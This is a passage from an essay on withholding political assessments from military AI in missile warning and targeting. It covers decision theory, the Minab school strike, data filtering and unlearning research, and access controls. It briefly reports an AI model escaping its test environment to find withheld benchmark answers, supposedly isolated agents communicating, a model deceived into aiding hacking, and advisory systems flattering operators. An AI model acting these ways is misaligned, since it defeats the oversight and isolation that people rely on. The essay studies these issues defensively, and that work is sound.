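Withholding could make the human's part harder to skip. A warning system might show no probability of attack until an official had entered an estimate of how likely an attack was that day. Making that estimate takes more thought than clicking "approve".

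Withholding an input works only if the software stops without it. Engineers could program a default value, such as even odds, and the system would then finish the calculation without human input. A language model may make an assumption instead of stopping. The scenarios in Jensen and colleagues' benchmark deliberately left out current alliances, yet models almost never declined to answer. GLM failed to give a valid answer most often, but did so only about 200 times in more than 47,000. The test was a little unfair because the models could not ask for more information. Still, a government could not rely on a model to detect missing information, so ordinary software around the model would have to enforce the stop.

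An officer could also enter the number the software requires without exercising any judgment, either by typing the same number at the start of every shift or by copying it from a forecasting system such as Preview.

The most serious objection to withholding is that an organisation in a hurry can connect the missing feed. There are reasonable arguments for doing so. The Heritage Foundation's *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* would leave humans to choose courses of action and targets, but argues that it would be irresponsible not to use AI models if they can predict an adversary's reactions better than people can. A model would need political information to make those predictions. If the diplomatic cables are already on the same network, an administrator might be able to give the model access in minutes. An officer could share their contents even faster by pasting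 a summary into the prompt.

This objection is largely right. Withholding cannot stop an organisation that has decided to let the machine do everything, but it can make a gradual move in that direction easier to see. Officers can slowly stop checking a machine's output without anyone having to approve the change. Connecting a feed, however, requires somebody to change an access setting, and the system can record who did it and alert people outside the unit. Pasting text into a prompt is harder to catch, though it would appear in the logs afterwards.

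The pressure to connect the feed will depend partly on how much officials trust the AI system. In a tabletop exercise that Wehsener and colleagues ran for their 2023 study, players trusted human advice more than AI advice. The researchers thought this distrust might fade as people got used to the technology. If it does, the demand for a connection will probably be greatest during a crisis, when officials most want a quick answer and have the least time to consider what they would lose by connecting the feed. A rule that the officials on duty could suspend alone would therefore offer little protection. The power to connect the feed would have to belong to someone outside the warning centre, and connecting it would have to take longer than a missile's flight.

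## What does withholding cost in accuracy, speed and lawful conduct?

Officials who want to connect a missing feed can cite a theorem that free information cannot lower the expected payoff of an ideal decision-maker. It goes back to the mathematician David Blackwell, who compared sources of evidence in papers of 1951 and 1953, and the statistician I. J. Good, who published a short proof in 1967. Anyone who wants to keep relevant facts from a machine has to explain why this result isn't decisive.

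### Why more information should help

In the earlier example, a government might give up a port for a ceasefire. Suppose holding the port is worth 10 points if the government means to keep it and minus 20 if the government is about to trade it away, because the soldiers who die there will have died for nothing. Doing nothing is worth 0. A planning assistant that estimates a 30% chance of a trade will recommend holding the port, since the expected value is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. An assistant told the government's position would recommend holding the port only when the government meant to keep it, for an expected value of 0.7 × 10 = 7. Withholding the position therefore lowers the expected value by 6 points.

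The general result concerns someone who picks an action and may first see a signal:

average over signals of (best expected payoff given the signal) ≥ best expected payoff without any signal

The inequality holds because a person who sees the signal can always ignore it and do what they would have done anyway. They switch to another action only when the signal makes it look better. If their probabilities are right, that action is better on average, though it can still turn out worse in a particular case.

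The proof assumes that a single agent receives the information, interprets it by Bayes' rule and acts on it for its own ends. It also assumes that nobody else behaves differently because the agent has the information. Each of these assumptions can fail for military AI, which makes it possible, but not certain, that withholding information helps.

### How the theorem can fail

A decision-support system advises officials, who make the final decision. If they could see what information the system had used and combined its output perfectly with their own knowledge, it would make no difference whether the system had the political assessment. Withholding the assessment therefore helps only if officials review the system's output less well when the system has it.

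Suppose a machine is wrong in 10% of cases without the assessment and in 5% with it. When the assessment is withheld, officials have information that the machine lacks and catch 60% of its errors, which leaves an error rate of 4%. When the machine has the assessment, officials have no additional information and catch only 10% of its errors, which leaves 4.5%. Withholding therefore results in slightly fewer errors. But if the officials with additional information also overturned 1% of the machine's correct answers, and the others overturned none, the error rate with withholding would rise to 4.9%, above the 4.5% without it.

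These invented numbers mainly illustrate how small the margin can be. The margin shrinks as models get better at using political information. If the informed machine were wrong in only 2% of cases, officials checking the uninformed machine would have to catch more than 82% of its errors to do better, even if they never overturned a correct answer.

The theorem can also fail when adversaries respond to what a machine reads. An ideal decision-maker would know how often political reports are forged and discount them accordingly, so even an unreliable source would be useful. But an opponent who learns that a machine reads diplomatic traffic has a new reason to forge it. Having the channel can then leave a government worse off, much as a negotiator who can be reached by phone is easier to threaten than one who cannot.

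A system's aims may also differ from its user's. IAPS warns that a decision-support system may tell operators what they want to hear, for example by understating civilian harm when accurate estimates would complicate the mission. Telling a system that the minister wants a strike would give it a strong cue about what to say, and withholding the government's aims would remove that cue. However, IAPS also warns that such systems may recommend escalation because they optimise tactics and give too little weight to political consequences. A system with no information about those consequences can hardly weigh them, so withholding could worsen this fault while reducing the first.

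### A dilemma in missile warning

Bläsius and Siekmann say that if the automatic parts of an early warning system ignore the world political situation, false alarms are always dangerous, even in peacetime, when a person in doubt would assume an error. They also say that taking the situation into account makes those parts depend on data that is highly vague, uncertain and incomplete.

The two computer scientists explain these terms with everyday examples. The rule that a car's owner is its current user is uncertain, because the owner's child may be driving. The rule that a heavy car needs a lot of fuel is vague, because "heavy" and "a lot" have no fixed boundaries. When information is incomplete, a program has to assume the typical case, for example that a bird can fly, and it will be wrong about an ostrich. Political reporting has all three defects. A government that recalls its ambassador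 may be preparing for war or protesting a speech. Analysts may call tension "high" without agreeing on what that means, and the file may omit secret talks that would change their assessment.

Bläsius and Siekmann add that a program can correct a false conclusion when it leads to a contradiction, but cannot detect the mistake if all its information is consistent. This is a serious problem for a machine limited to sensors, because nothing in a satellite's data contradicts five bright spots over a missile field. An official who knew that the two governments had just signed a treaty would at least see a conflict.

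*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* makes a similar argument about the training tape that caused the false alarm of November 1979. According to the article, an AI that combined all the early warning data would almost certainly have reported a real attack, because a realistic tape contains the data that a real attack would produce. Someone had to look outside that data to recognise the error. But the case is weaker support for providing political context than it first appears. A machine might have spotted the mistake without any information about Soviet intentions if it had read directly from the sensors of other warning systems, which showed no launches, or had been told that a technician had loaded a tape.

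Bläsius and Siekmann acknowledge that vague political data is as much a problem for people as for machines. Withholding it from the machine leaves an official to interpret the same poor data, but a mistake about politics then can't also corrupt the machine's report. A government that keeps the option of launching on warning has to decide which kind of error it prefers.

### A thousand harmless events

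Suppose a warning system records 1,000 harmless but ambiguous events a year, such as research rockets, large fires and satellites burning up in the atmosphere. Of these, 900 occur in calm periods and 100 in crises. If the system has no data on whether there is a crisis, it has to treat them all alike. If it forwards 5%, officials receive 50 false alarms a year, 45 of them in calm periods.

A machine that was told when relations were calm could forward only 0.5% in those periods. It would send 4.5 false alarms in calm periods and 5 in crises, or 9.5 altogether. By this measure, withholding that information adds about 40 false alarms a year.

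The stricter machine, however, is more likely to miss a surprise attack in a calm period. How much more likely depends on how different attacks look from harmless events. Suppose the machine scores every event, and the scores of harmless events and attacks follow bell curves of the same width. If the average attack scores three standard deviations above the average harmless event, a threshold that flags 5% of harmless events misses about 9% of attacks, and one that flags 0.5% misses about 34%. If better sensors put the averages four standard deviations apart, the same change in threshold raises the share of missed attacks from about 1% to 8%.

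The stricter threshold for calm periods still looks attractive if the timing of attacks doesn't depend on the system's sensitivity. If the chance of an attack in a calm hour is 1 in 10 million, as in the earlier example, an attack will come about once in 1,100 years of calm. Even with the poorer sensors, the stricter threshold would miss one additional attack in about 4,600 years and prevent some 40 false alarms every year. But an opponent who knew that the system was less sensitive in calm periods would have a reason to create a calm period before attacking. A system without information about whether relations are calm is equally sensitive throughout, which is probably the best argument for accepting its extra alarms.

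Officials could also do the screening themselves. Fifty alarms a year is about one a week, a modest load compared with what American warning staff handled during the Cold War. The officials would need the machine's score or likelihood ratio for each event, because they could not tell the few strong signals from the many weak ones by the alarm alone.

Even then, officials could not recover signals the machine had already discarded, and in a crisis they might want to see weaker ones than the 5% it forwards. Engineers could set the threshold low enough for the worst crisis and accept more false alarms the rest of the year. Or they could give officials a dial with "calm" and "crisis" settings, but the chosen setting would give the machine part of the political assessment.

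### Lawful strikes that do political harm

Most targeting decisions don't involve an alarm, and in those the loss of accuracy takes a different form. *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (Summers, 2026) describes how British targeting doctrine divides the work between a legal adviser, who considers whether the armed forces could strike a target in compliance with international law, and a policy adviser, who considers whether they should. The legal adviser applies established rules to a given situation, but no fixed rule answers the policy adviser's question.

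Summers argues that a lawful strike can still do more harm than good. It might anger a third country whose support a peace settlement needs, split a coalition, or lose the cooperation of local people who have been providing intelligence. Summers gives the example of a compound in a crowded district where intelligence has located a senior commander responsible for scores of coalition deaths. The target is positively identified and a strike is legally viable. If this commander's brother is secretly negotiating a ceasefire, software without that information will still rank the compound near the top of its list, which is correct by the software's criteria.

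Withholding information is expected to produce bad recommendations of this kind, and the policy adviser is there to catch them. Summers thinks allied governments should agree which judgments remain human before they fully integrate these systems, which fits well with withholding. But Summers also wants the technology to improve oversight, and a tool without information about the coalition or the negotiations can't help much in deciding whether to act.

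A commander could give the software the conclusion without the reason. American forces already keep a restricted target list of lawful targets that they may attack only under certain conditions. An officer could put the compound on that list without mentioning the brother, and the software would stop recommending it. This avoids much of the wasted planning, although the restriction is itself a clue, like the instruction to ignore the port. The officer also has to know in advance which targets are sensitive.

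### Minutes and working hours

How much time withholding adds to the assessment of a missile alarm depends mostly on preparation. Bläsius and Siekmann write that automatic recognition is often based on hundreds of features, which nobody could check in the few minutes available even if the system displayed them. A political assessment doesn't require that kind of check. If officials have recorded an estimate at the start of the shift, combining it with the machine's result takes seconds. If they haven't, a three-minute call to the foreign ministry would take almost a third of the ten minutes of missile flight that might remain after detection and the first conferences.

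Targeting staff may have more time for each decision, but they have far more decisions to make. Maven suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran campaign, according to The Decoder. If a policy adviser spent five minutes on each, the work would take 83 hours, or more than ten eight-hour shifts. A military without enough advisers would have to slow down, review targets in groups, or let some through without anyone asking the political question. Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

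How much this delay matters depends on the target. A naval base does not move, so advisers can review it months before a war. A mobile missile launcher may move within minutes, and a cruise missile approaching a city leaves no time to consult anyone. Withholding therefore does the least harm for fixed targets, but an armed force also has the least excuse for not checking everything else about those sites.

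### The duty to check

The law of armed conflict limits what a military may leave unchecked. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. They must also take all feasible precautions in choosing their weapons and methods, and refrain from attacks likely to cause excessive civilian casualties. Armed forces must take constant care to spare civilians during operations. The United States is not a party to the treaty, but Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* describes the duty of precaution as binding customary law.

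What is feasible depends on the time and resources available. Just Security argues that the feasibility standard requires at least reasonably current target data. A related rule in Article 52 requires attackers to presume, in case of doubt, that a place normally used for civilian purposes, such as a school, is still civilian.

Article 57 places its duties on people and has no rule about what information software must have. A military could in principle comply with the law while withholding a map of schools from its targeting software, if a planner checked every target against the map. In practice, this would be very hard to defend. If connecting the map is easy and would catch errors that tired officers miss, a government that withholds it can hardly claim to have done everything feasible.

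It would also be unfair to the officers. Just Security notes that American military law makes negligent dereliction of duty an offence, even without proof that anyone intended to hit a civilian building. An officer who had to work alone to compare 1,000 targets with a map of schools in a day would be legally responsible for a task that nobody could do well.

American forces keep a no-strike list of places that the law protects, including hospitals, schools and embassies. The list is useful only if it reaches whoever selects or attacks the target. In October 2015 an American aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing at least 42 people. The military's own investigation found that the hospital was on the list, but that the crew had taken off early without the data. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) groups that strike with a mistaken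 attack in Afghanistan in August 2021, which killed ten civilians, and the attack on the school at Minab.

### What went wrong at Minab

The basic facts of the Minab strike are well established, although the United States had not publicly accepted responsibility by mid-October 2026. American investigators preliminarily found in March that their own forces were probably responsible. Video shows a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the naval base next to the school that day, and the United States is the only country in the war known to use Tomahawks, according to Just Security. But President Trump said in the summer, "I don't think it was us" (AP, 2026).

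The number of victims remains disputed. Iranian state media put it at 168 children and 14 adults, according to Egypt Independent, while Bloomberg counted more than 150 dead, at least 123 of them children, in a September investigation. AP found in July that there was still no complete list of the dead and that nobody had established how many missiles hit the school.

Outdated data played a central part in the strike. The Defense Intelligence Agency still labelled the building as a military target years after it became a school. Officers at Central Command, which ran the campaign, reportedly used that label to prepare the strike without checking it against current images. According to KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, they could have seen that a fence and a separate entrance divided the school from the base by 2016, and images from December 2025 showed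 dozens of people apparently playing in the courtyard.

According to *Los Angeles Times* reporting that The Decoder summarises, the intelligence analyst whose note the targeting officers missed had recorded the changes in 2019 in a digital tool with no link to the official target database. That database dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on manual entries. Its automated replacement is years late. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating its entry. An optional procedure called target vetting checks the intelligence behind a target, but it is unclear whether anyone used it.

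The Decoder also cites a *New York Times* report that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, three years after the fence went up, so its age alone would not explain the mistake. The more important failure was probably that people kept relying on an old label that even this imagery could have shown to be wrong.

AI's role is less certain. In March, former officials and others familiar with the operation blamed human failures, according to a Semafor report summarised in Newser's *Human Error, Not AI, Blamed in Iran School Strike* (2026). In September, Bloomberg cited officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review who listed overreliance on AI among the causes, along with flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images and staff cuts. Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026) relays these findings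 under a headline that overstates them. The two accounts are compatible, because relying too heavily on software is a human error. How the software handled this building is not public. In October, Pentagon officials intended to withhold the review until after the November elections, according to DeCamp's *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (2026).

Lawyers agree more about the failure to check than about whether it was a crime. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) concluded within two weeks that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. Just Security regards that failure as a violation in its own right, but doubts that it was a war crime under the Rome Statute, the International Criminal Court's treaty, which requires intent. But in September a UN fact-finding mission called the strike an indiscriminate attack that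 resulted from a reckless failure to verify the target, and concluded that American operations that day had led to war crimes. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have made a more convincing case.

Minab was not a test of withholding, because nobody deliberately kept the analyst's note from the targeting software as a safeguard. But to prevent such errors, some targeting experts want to share more information, not less. They propose connecting more systems and having software compare targets with public sources such as Google Maps, so that a person can look into any mismatch. This is the right approach for facts like the location of a school.

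### Political assessment and protective information

A workable rule therefore has to separate political assessment from protective information, meaning facts showing that a person or place is protected from attack or that a suspicious event is harmless. A view about what Iran's leaders would do after losing a naval base is political assessment, while the fact that one of the buildings is a school is protective information. A current map would have revealed the school, but better political judgment about Iran would not have.

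The reasons for withholding are also much weaker for protective information. An official can remember one judgment about an opponent and apply it to every alarm, but nobody can remember thousands of schools and clinics. Both the human and the machine should have this information, preferably from separate sources, so that comparing the two databases might reveal an error in one of them.

A fact's political importance doesn't decide its category. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly because of an outdated map. The diplomatic consequences were severe, but preventing the attack required only the embassy's correct address. Norway announced its 1995 research rocket in advance, but the notice failed to reach the Russian radar crews. A launch notice comes from diplomats, but a warning system should receive it because it shows that a particular launch is harmless.

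Adversaries can forge protective information too, for instance by registering an ammunition store as a clinic, but withholding the register of clinics for that reason would risk a much worse error. Without a true entry, the software may recommend an attack on patients, while a false entry only delays a strike until a person has investigated. The legal presumption in favour of civilian use also supports giving the software the register and asking people to examine suspicious entries.

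Ceasefires are harder to classify because the same fact can protect people and reveal policy. Once a truce covers a town, the targeting software needs the boundary, but not what each side conceded or whether ministers expect the truce to last. Staff could enter only the boundary, but this takes work because a single diplomatic cable may contain both the boundary and the political details. A rule that kept the whole cable from the software would withhold the boundary too.

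## Can a capable model be kept from working out what it was not told?

Targeting software that receives the boundary of a truce, but not the diplomatic cable describing the talks, could still infer that the two sides had negotiated. How much more it could infer depends on what its training covered about wars and diplomacy. A radar classifier is trained on neither subject, so it is easy to keep it from inferring more. A general language model has been trained on decades of news and history, and its orders from officers contain clues about their government's plans.

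### What the daily work gives away

An engineer can list everything a radar classifier receives, such as each object's speed and signal strength. A crisis could affect those readings, but the classifier has never learned what a crisis is. It could still pick up a political pattern by accident. If most of the hostile tracks in its training data came from one tense autumn and the data included dates, the classifier might learn to treat every autumn track as suspicious. Engineers can prevent that by removing the dates.

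A language model has this week's news only if somebody supplies it, but its training data covers how armies behaved before past wars and which governments have been quarrelling for years.

Suppose a brigade uses such a model as a logistics assistant. The staff tell it nothing about politics, but in one week they ask it to process three unusual requests. The last column of the table gives an invented likelihood ratio for each request, which is how many times more likely the request would be from a brigade about to go into combat than from one that is not.

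| Request | What the assistant could conclude | Harmless explanation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three times the usual diesel, for a depot near the eastern border | Vehicles will travel a long way from that depot, soon after the delivery date | A large exercise | 3 |
| No leave from the 10th | Commanders expect to need everybody from that date | A large exercise or an inspection | 4 |
| 600 units of blood for a field hospital by the 12th | Commanders expect many wounded within weeks, because donated red cells keep for only about six weeks | Replacing expired stock | 15 |

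If the chance of combat in an ordinary month is 1% and the three clues are independent, the assistant should multiply the odds by 3 × 4 × 15 = 180, which raises the chance to about 65%. The clues are not quite independent, since one large exercise would explain both the diesel and the cancelled leave. Counting those two as a single clue with a ratio of 4 gives about 38%. Both figures are far above 1%, and the assistant would also have a place and a rough date. It could probably identify the opponent from the depot's position and general knowledge of the region.

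However, the assistant can't tell from the requests whether the government intends to fight. A bluffing government has to order the same fuel and blood, or the opponent may see through the bluff. The assistant also can't tell whether ministers would call off the operation in return for a concession. It can therefore infer military preparations much more easily than the intentions behind them. This helps withholding work, because officials most need to hold the intentions separately.

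The staff could try to hide even the preparations by giving the fuel orders to one copy of the model and the blood orders to another, but then neither copy could plan a convoy that carries both. The staff could also add fake orders, but somebody would have to keep accurate records elsewhere and stop the fake deliveries, which would use up much of the time the assistant was supposed to save.

### Piecing together scattered facts

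Researchers have studied this kind of inference because it could undermine attempts to remove dangerous facts from training data. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) further trained GPT-3.5 on thousands of statements about the distances and directions between well-known cities and five places identified only by codes, such as "City 50337". The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres from the coded places, and the researchers added small errors to the distances. Afterwards the model could identify City 50337 as Paris and answer questions about its country and food, without writing out any reasoning.

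In other tasks, models inferred the bias of a coin from individual flips and the definition of a mathematical function from examples of its results. Treutlein and colleagues found this ability unreliable, particularly in smaller models and for complex patterns. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task where they compared the two, and both models are now obsolete.

The logistics assistant has an easier problem, because all its clues are in its prompt when it answers. In 2024, however, GPT-3.5 did worse when the researchers put up to 200 clues in the prompt than it had after training on them. They did not let it reason step by step, as current models routinely do, so the result is weak evidence of what an assistant in late 2026 could infer from a week of orders.

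A follow-up, *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), studied how models use facts from earlier training to explain examples they are given later. An assistant would be making a similar inference if it had learned from histories of the Falklands War how a navy prepares to sail, and then recognised the same pattern in this month's orders.

Deleting a secret from a trained model doesn't solve the problem, because the model may still infer it from related facts. In an example from the Harry Potter novels, given by Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, a model may lose the fact that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings but retain the fact that they have the same parents. The researchers tried to remove 100 such facts, along with the facts that supported them, from each of two recent open models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B.

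Removing the supporting facts as well made the targets much harder to reconstruct, but it could also destroy a lot of harmless knowledge. With one method, 93% of Gemma's answers about neighbouring facts were unchanged when the researchers removed only the targets, compared with 20% when they also removed all the supporting facts. With two other methods, the figure fell to zero. Removing only a carefully chosen set of supporting facts kept 84% of the neighbouring answers but left more ways to reconstruct the targets.

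Political secrets probably have even more supporting facts than family relationships in a novel. To stop a model from inferring that a government would give up a port, developers might have to remove information about the port's falling trade, the finance minister's complaints about its cost and the terms of earlier treaties. The model would then be bad at planning anything that involved the port.

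### Removing a subject before training

Data filtering leaves a subject out of the training data, which avoids the difficulty of deleting the knowledge later. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), one of the largest public experiments with this method, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several language models from scratch, aiming to keep them ignorant of biology that could help somebody make a biological weapon. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and was trained on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words).

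The researchers had another model draw up a list of keywords from about 24,000 documents on the subject. Their strict filter removed every document that contained at least two of the keywords, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training. In the final phase, a milder filter sent the flagged documents to a classifier and kept those the classifier judged harmless. The filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

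On one form of the test, the filtered models did no better than chance, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. When the researchers fine-tuned the models on about 300 million tokens of the missing subject, over 10,000 training steps, the filtered models resisted relearning it far better than models with safeguards added after training, which usually fail within a few hundred steps. Further training on Wikipedia articles did not restore the knowledge, although it quickly undid the main rival safeguard. This matters because a defence ministry might fine-tune a model for ordinary reasons and accidentally undo its ignorance.

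O'Brien and colleagues found the main limit of filtering when they supplied the missing knowledge at run time. They wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked each with and without the abstract. The filtered models answered well when given the abstract, so filtering had removed the facts but not the ability to understand and use them. An officer who pastes in a diplomatic cable, or a search tool that finds one, can therefore undo the filtering for that conversation.

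Newer experiments give mixed evidence. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) tested removing individual tokens from training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as the test subject. The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. The method worked better on larger models. The largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. With whole-document filtering, the equivalent figure was about 1/30.

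Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, found that a filtered model with 1 billion parameters needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical papers, roughly the length of a novel, to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. When they also trained the model to do badly on some of the removed documents, it needed about 2.1 million tokens, or about 20 times as many. Both figures are far below the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the experiments measured different things. Learning to predict the wording of medical papers is probably much easier than learning to answer hard questions about dangerous biology.

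Anyone who still has the withheld material may be able to restore the knowledge completely. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) found that filtering made a protein model worse at tasks involving viruses, but that training it on the withheld data afterwards left no measurable difference from an unfiltered model. A government has the political files it would withhold, so its own engineers could easily do the same. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes an alternative that confines knowledge of a subject to particular parts of the model, which developers can then remove. In a test with biology articles from Wikipedia, the removed knowledge took as long to relearn as it did after strict filtering. This method might suit a ministry that wanted versions of the same model with and without a subject.

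A skill that depends on general ability is harder to filter out. The Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model that anyone can download. According to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), the released version solved 81% of the tasks in the company's hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material and 33.3% for the previous model, K3. The filtering therefore removed only about a sixth of the unfiltered version's improvement over K3.

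The timing of Moonshot's cuts may be part of the reason. Moonshot's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more post-training, the stage after a model's main training, so the company presumably removed the material only from that stage. But hacking also draws on ordinary programming, which Moonshot was trying to improve.

Political judgment, like hacking, is probably harder to filter out of training data than the details of a virus. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, and politics appears in news, history, biographies, novels and travel guides. Even a thorough filter would miss some of it, and a model may learn from what remains. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model trained on English documents, picked up some basic French from phrases quoted in them. A filter strict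 enough to remove politics would also remove much of what makes a planning assistant useful, and it couldn't hide this week's ceasefire offer, which was made after the model was trained.

### Permissions, networks and other agents

Recent secrets have to stay out of the model's reach while it is running. Militaries already have a method for this, based on two rules that computer security specialists worked out in the 1970s. A program may not read files above its own clearance level, and once it has read a file, it may not write anything where programs not cleared for that file can read it. Separate networks enforce the rules physically, because a machine with no connection to a file cannot open it. To withhold political assessments this way, a government would have to put them in a separate category that is closed to the AI system.

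Retrieval tools can break the reading rule in ways that are easy to overlook. Suppose a search tool indexes every file but checks permissions only when somebody opens one. An assistant that searches for the port might see the title "Ceasefire terms: transfer of port" in the results, which would reveal the secret even if the tool then refused to open the file. To prevent this, administrators would need to build a separate index from only the files the assistant may read.

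People can also pass on restricted information without its label. A planner who has seen the ceasefire terms might write "no repairs to the port after 1 May" in a supply plan that contains no political words, and access software would let a restricted assistant read the plan. An assistant that is allowed to read the terms could also leave a similar note in shared memory, where a restricted assistant will find it.

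It is much harder to keep a model from working out withheld information when it can communicate with other AI agents. A restricted logistics agent might ask an agent with access to the political files whether new cranes for the port would be worth the money. If the answer is no, the logistics agent can guess why without opening a forbidden file. Even if the second agent can only answer yes or no, 20 answers can distinguish more than a million possibilities, so the number of questions has to be limited too.

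Isolation can also fail when its designers think it is working. METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI systems, found that roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another. Constantin also reports that Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment to look online for a benchmark's answers, which its testers had withheld to make the test meaningful. A planning assistant under pressure to produce a good plan could have a similar reason to look for the government's aims.

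A stricter system would make the restriction follow the information. Any agent that read a political file would become restricted, and so would everything it wrote. This would close most of the gaps, but after a few weeks of shared documents, a large part of the staff's work could be off limits to the logistics assistant. An officer would then have to release individual items, such as the boundary of a truce, and a tired officer releasing hundreds a day would make mistakes.

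### Three kinds of ignorance

How much these failures matter depends on the government's aim. It might want to prevent the model from learning a fact at all, to prevent it from using the fact in a particular calculation, or only to withhold the authoritative version. For example, a model that has read newspaper speculation about a ceasefire has some information about it, but not the terms the cabinet approved.

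**The model does not know.** A secret can be kept from a radar classifier. It can also be kept from a language model if it is recent, leaves few traces in the model's work and stays out of its files, but the general political situation can't be. The obvious test is to ask the model, but the questions need care because a model can sometimes pick the right answer without knowing the subject. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer would score 46% on the standard four-option test of dangerous biology, where random guessing would score 25%. They therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone.

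Asking the assistant about a secret can also reveal the secret to it. A tester could instead ask it to assign a probability to each of five ports that the government might give up, only one of which is the true answer, and then delete that copy of the assistant. The tester would ask the same question of a second copy that has never seen the staff's work. If the first copy gives the true answer 60% and the second gives it 20%, the secret may have leaked or the assistant may have inferred it. One such result could be luck, so the tester would need to repeat the test with many secrets.

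If developers have tried to delete knowledge from a model, a wrong answer doesn't show that the knowledge is gone. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) found that supposedly erased knowledge persisted in a network and resurfaced after further training, even on other data. The paper leaves open whether the findings apply to larger models in practical use, but checking for this takes little effort. A tester can train a copy of the model a little further and see whether the knowledge returns faster than in a model that never had it.

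The simplest approach is to tell the model to ignore what it knows about the politics, but this doesn't work well. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) tested nine models on 470 forecasting questions with known outcomes, some of them about geopolitics. The researchers told the models to use only knowledge from before a certain date. If the models had obeyed, they would have done equally well on events from before and after the end of their training. But the instruction failed to make them behave as if they were really ignorant.

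A more reliable approach is to calculate the likelihood ratio in a separate program that has no access to political files. Where a language model has to do the work, a tester can run the same sensor data many times with a reassuring political file and many times with an alarming one. If the model is not using the politics, then for every possible answer:

P(answer | sensor data, reassuring file) = P(answer | sensor data, alarming file)

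Computer scientists call this property non-interference. The test needs many runs because a language model's answers vary, and passing it with two files doesn't guarantee that a third file would have no effect. Engineers can inspect the code of a small separate program and confirm that it takes no political input.

The most realistic goal is to keep the authoritative version of the information from a capable planning assistant, because the assistant can still read newspapers and make guesses. Access controls only have to cover a limited set of documents and the people who discuss them. To test the controls, administrators could put dummy files containing invented code words in the restricted archive and search the assistant's output for those words. The search would reveal copied text but could miss a paraphrase, so administrators would also need to check the records of which files each agent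 had opened.

The human's advantage is smaller under this arrangement. If the assistant correctly guesses the government's position 70% of the time, a minister who knows the position can correct it in the other 30% of cases. If a better model guesses correctly 95% of the time, the minister has only 5% left to correct and may stop checking. The minister could also mistake a correct guess for independent confirmation that the policy is sound. A government would therefore have to measure how well each new model guesses, for example by asking a copy each week to predict ministers' decisions and comparing its answers with what they had decided.

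## How does withholding compare with other limits on automated authority?

A government can restrict what a model may do or give officials longer to decide. These limits are much better known than withholding, and some are already law or official policy. They would work even if a capable model could guess the government's political aims or had all the political information.

### Approval by one person or two

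The simplest limit is to require human approval of each action, the "human in the loop" that armed forces already promise. Elise Annett and James Giordano of the US National Defense University argue in Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control* that by the time a person is asked to approve a strike, algorithms may already have positioned forces and prioritised targets, leaving that person few options. Requiring approval for those earlier steps too would sacrifice the speed that makes the software attractive.

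In an article for INSS, the same authors suggest requiring a human check at defined escalation thresholds. For example, software might choose a drone's search route on its own but need approval before proposing any strike inside a third country.

A two-person rule requires a second authorised person to agree. In an American missile launch centre, two officers must turn their keys together. This protects well against one officer who is malicious or confused, but the crew only checks that the order is genuine and cannot judge whether the attack that prompted it is real. The president can order nuclear use alone. Requiring the defence secretary to agree as well would do little to protect against a machine's error if the secretary had no separate information.

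### Limits in and around the software

Technical limits stop a system from acting outside its permissions, whatever it concludes. Burak Oktenli, writing for the Modern War Institute, argues that the limit should sit outside the model, because an adversary who can deceive the model can't use the same arguments on a separate program or hardware switch that checks for a valid authorisation. In November 2025 an AI developer disclosed that a state-linked attacker had used its model in a hacking campaign against roughly 30 organisations, after convincing the model that the work was an authorised defensive exercise.

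Oktenli would also make the system pause before any high-stakes action and abort if no authorisation arrives in time. The permissions would depend on the target. A drone could reposition itself or collect more data without authorisation, but a person would have to authorise a strike near protected civilian buildings.

Wei and Shu also put the limit in a layer outside the model. They would send ambiguous or high-consequence cases to a more senior reviewer. They warn that a system that stops whenever its model is unavailable may be safer but is strategically brittle, so they want a fallback ready.

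These limits work well when software controls a weapon, but less well when it only advises, because an officer who believes a bad recommendation will give a valid authorisation.

Another approach is to build the commander's intent into the software beforehand as constraints. Annett and Giordano propose a version of this that they describe with a formula, which amounts to:

governed behaviour S(f) = weighting W(f) × the system's own behaviour A(f)

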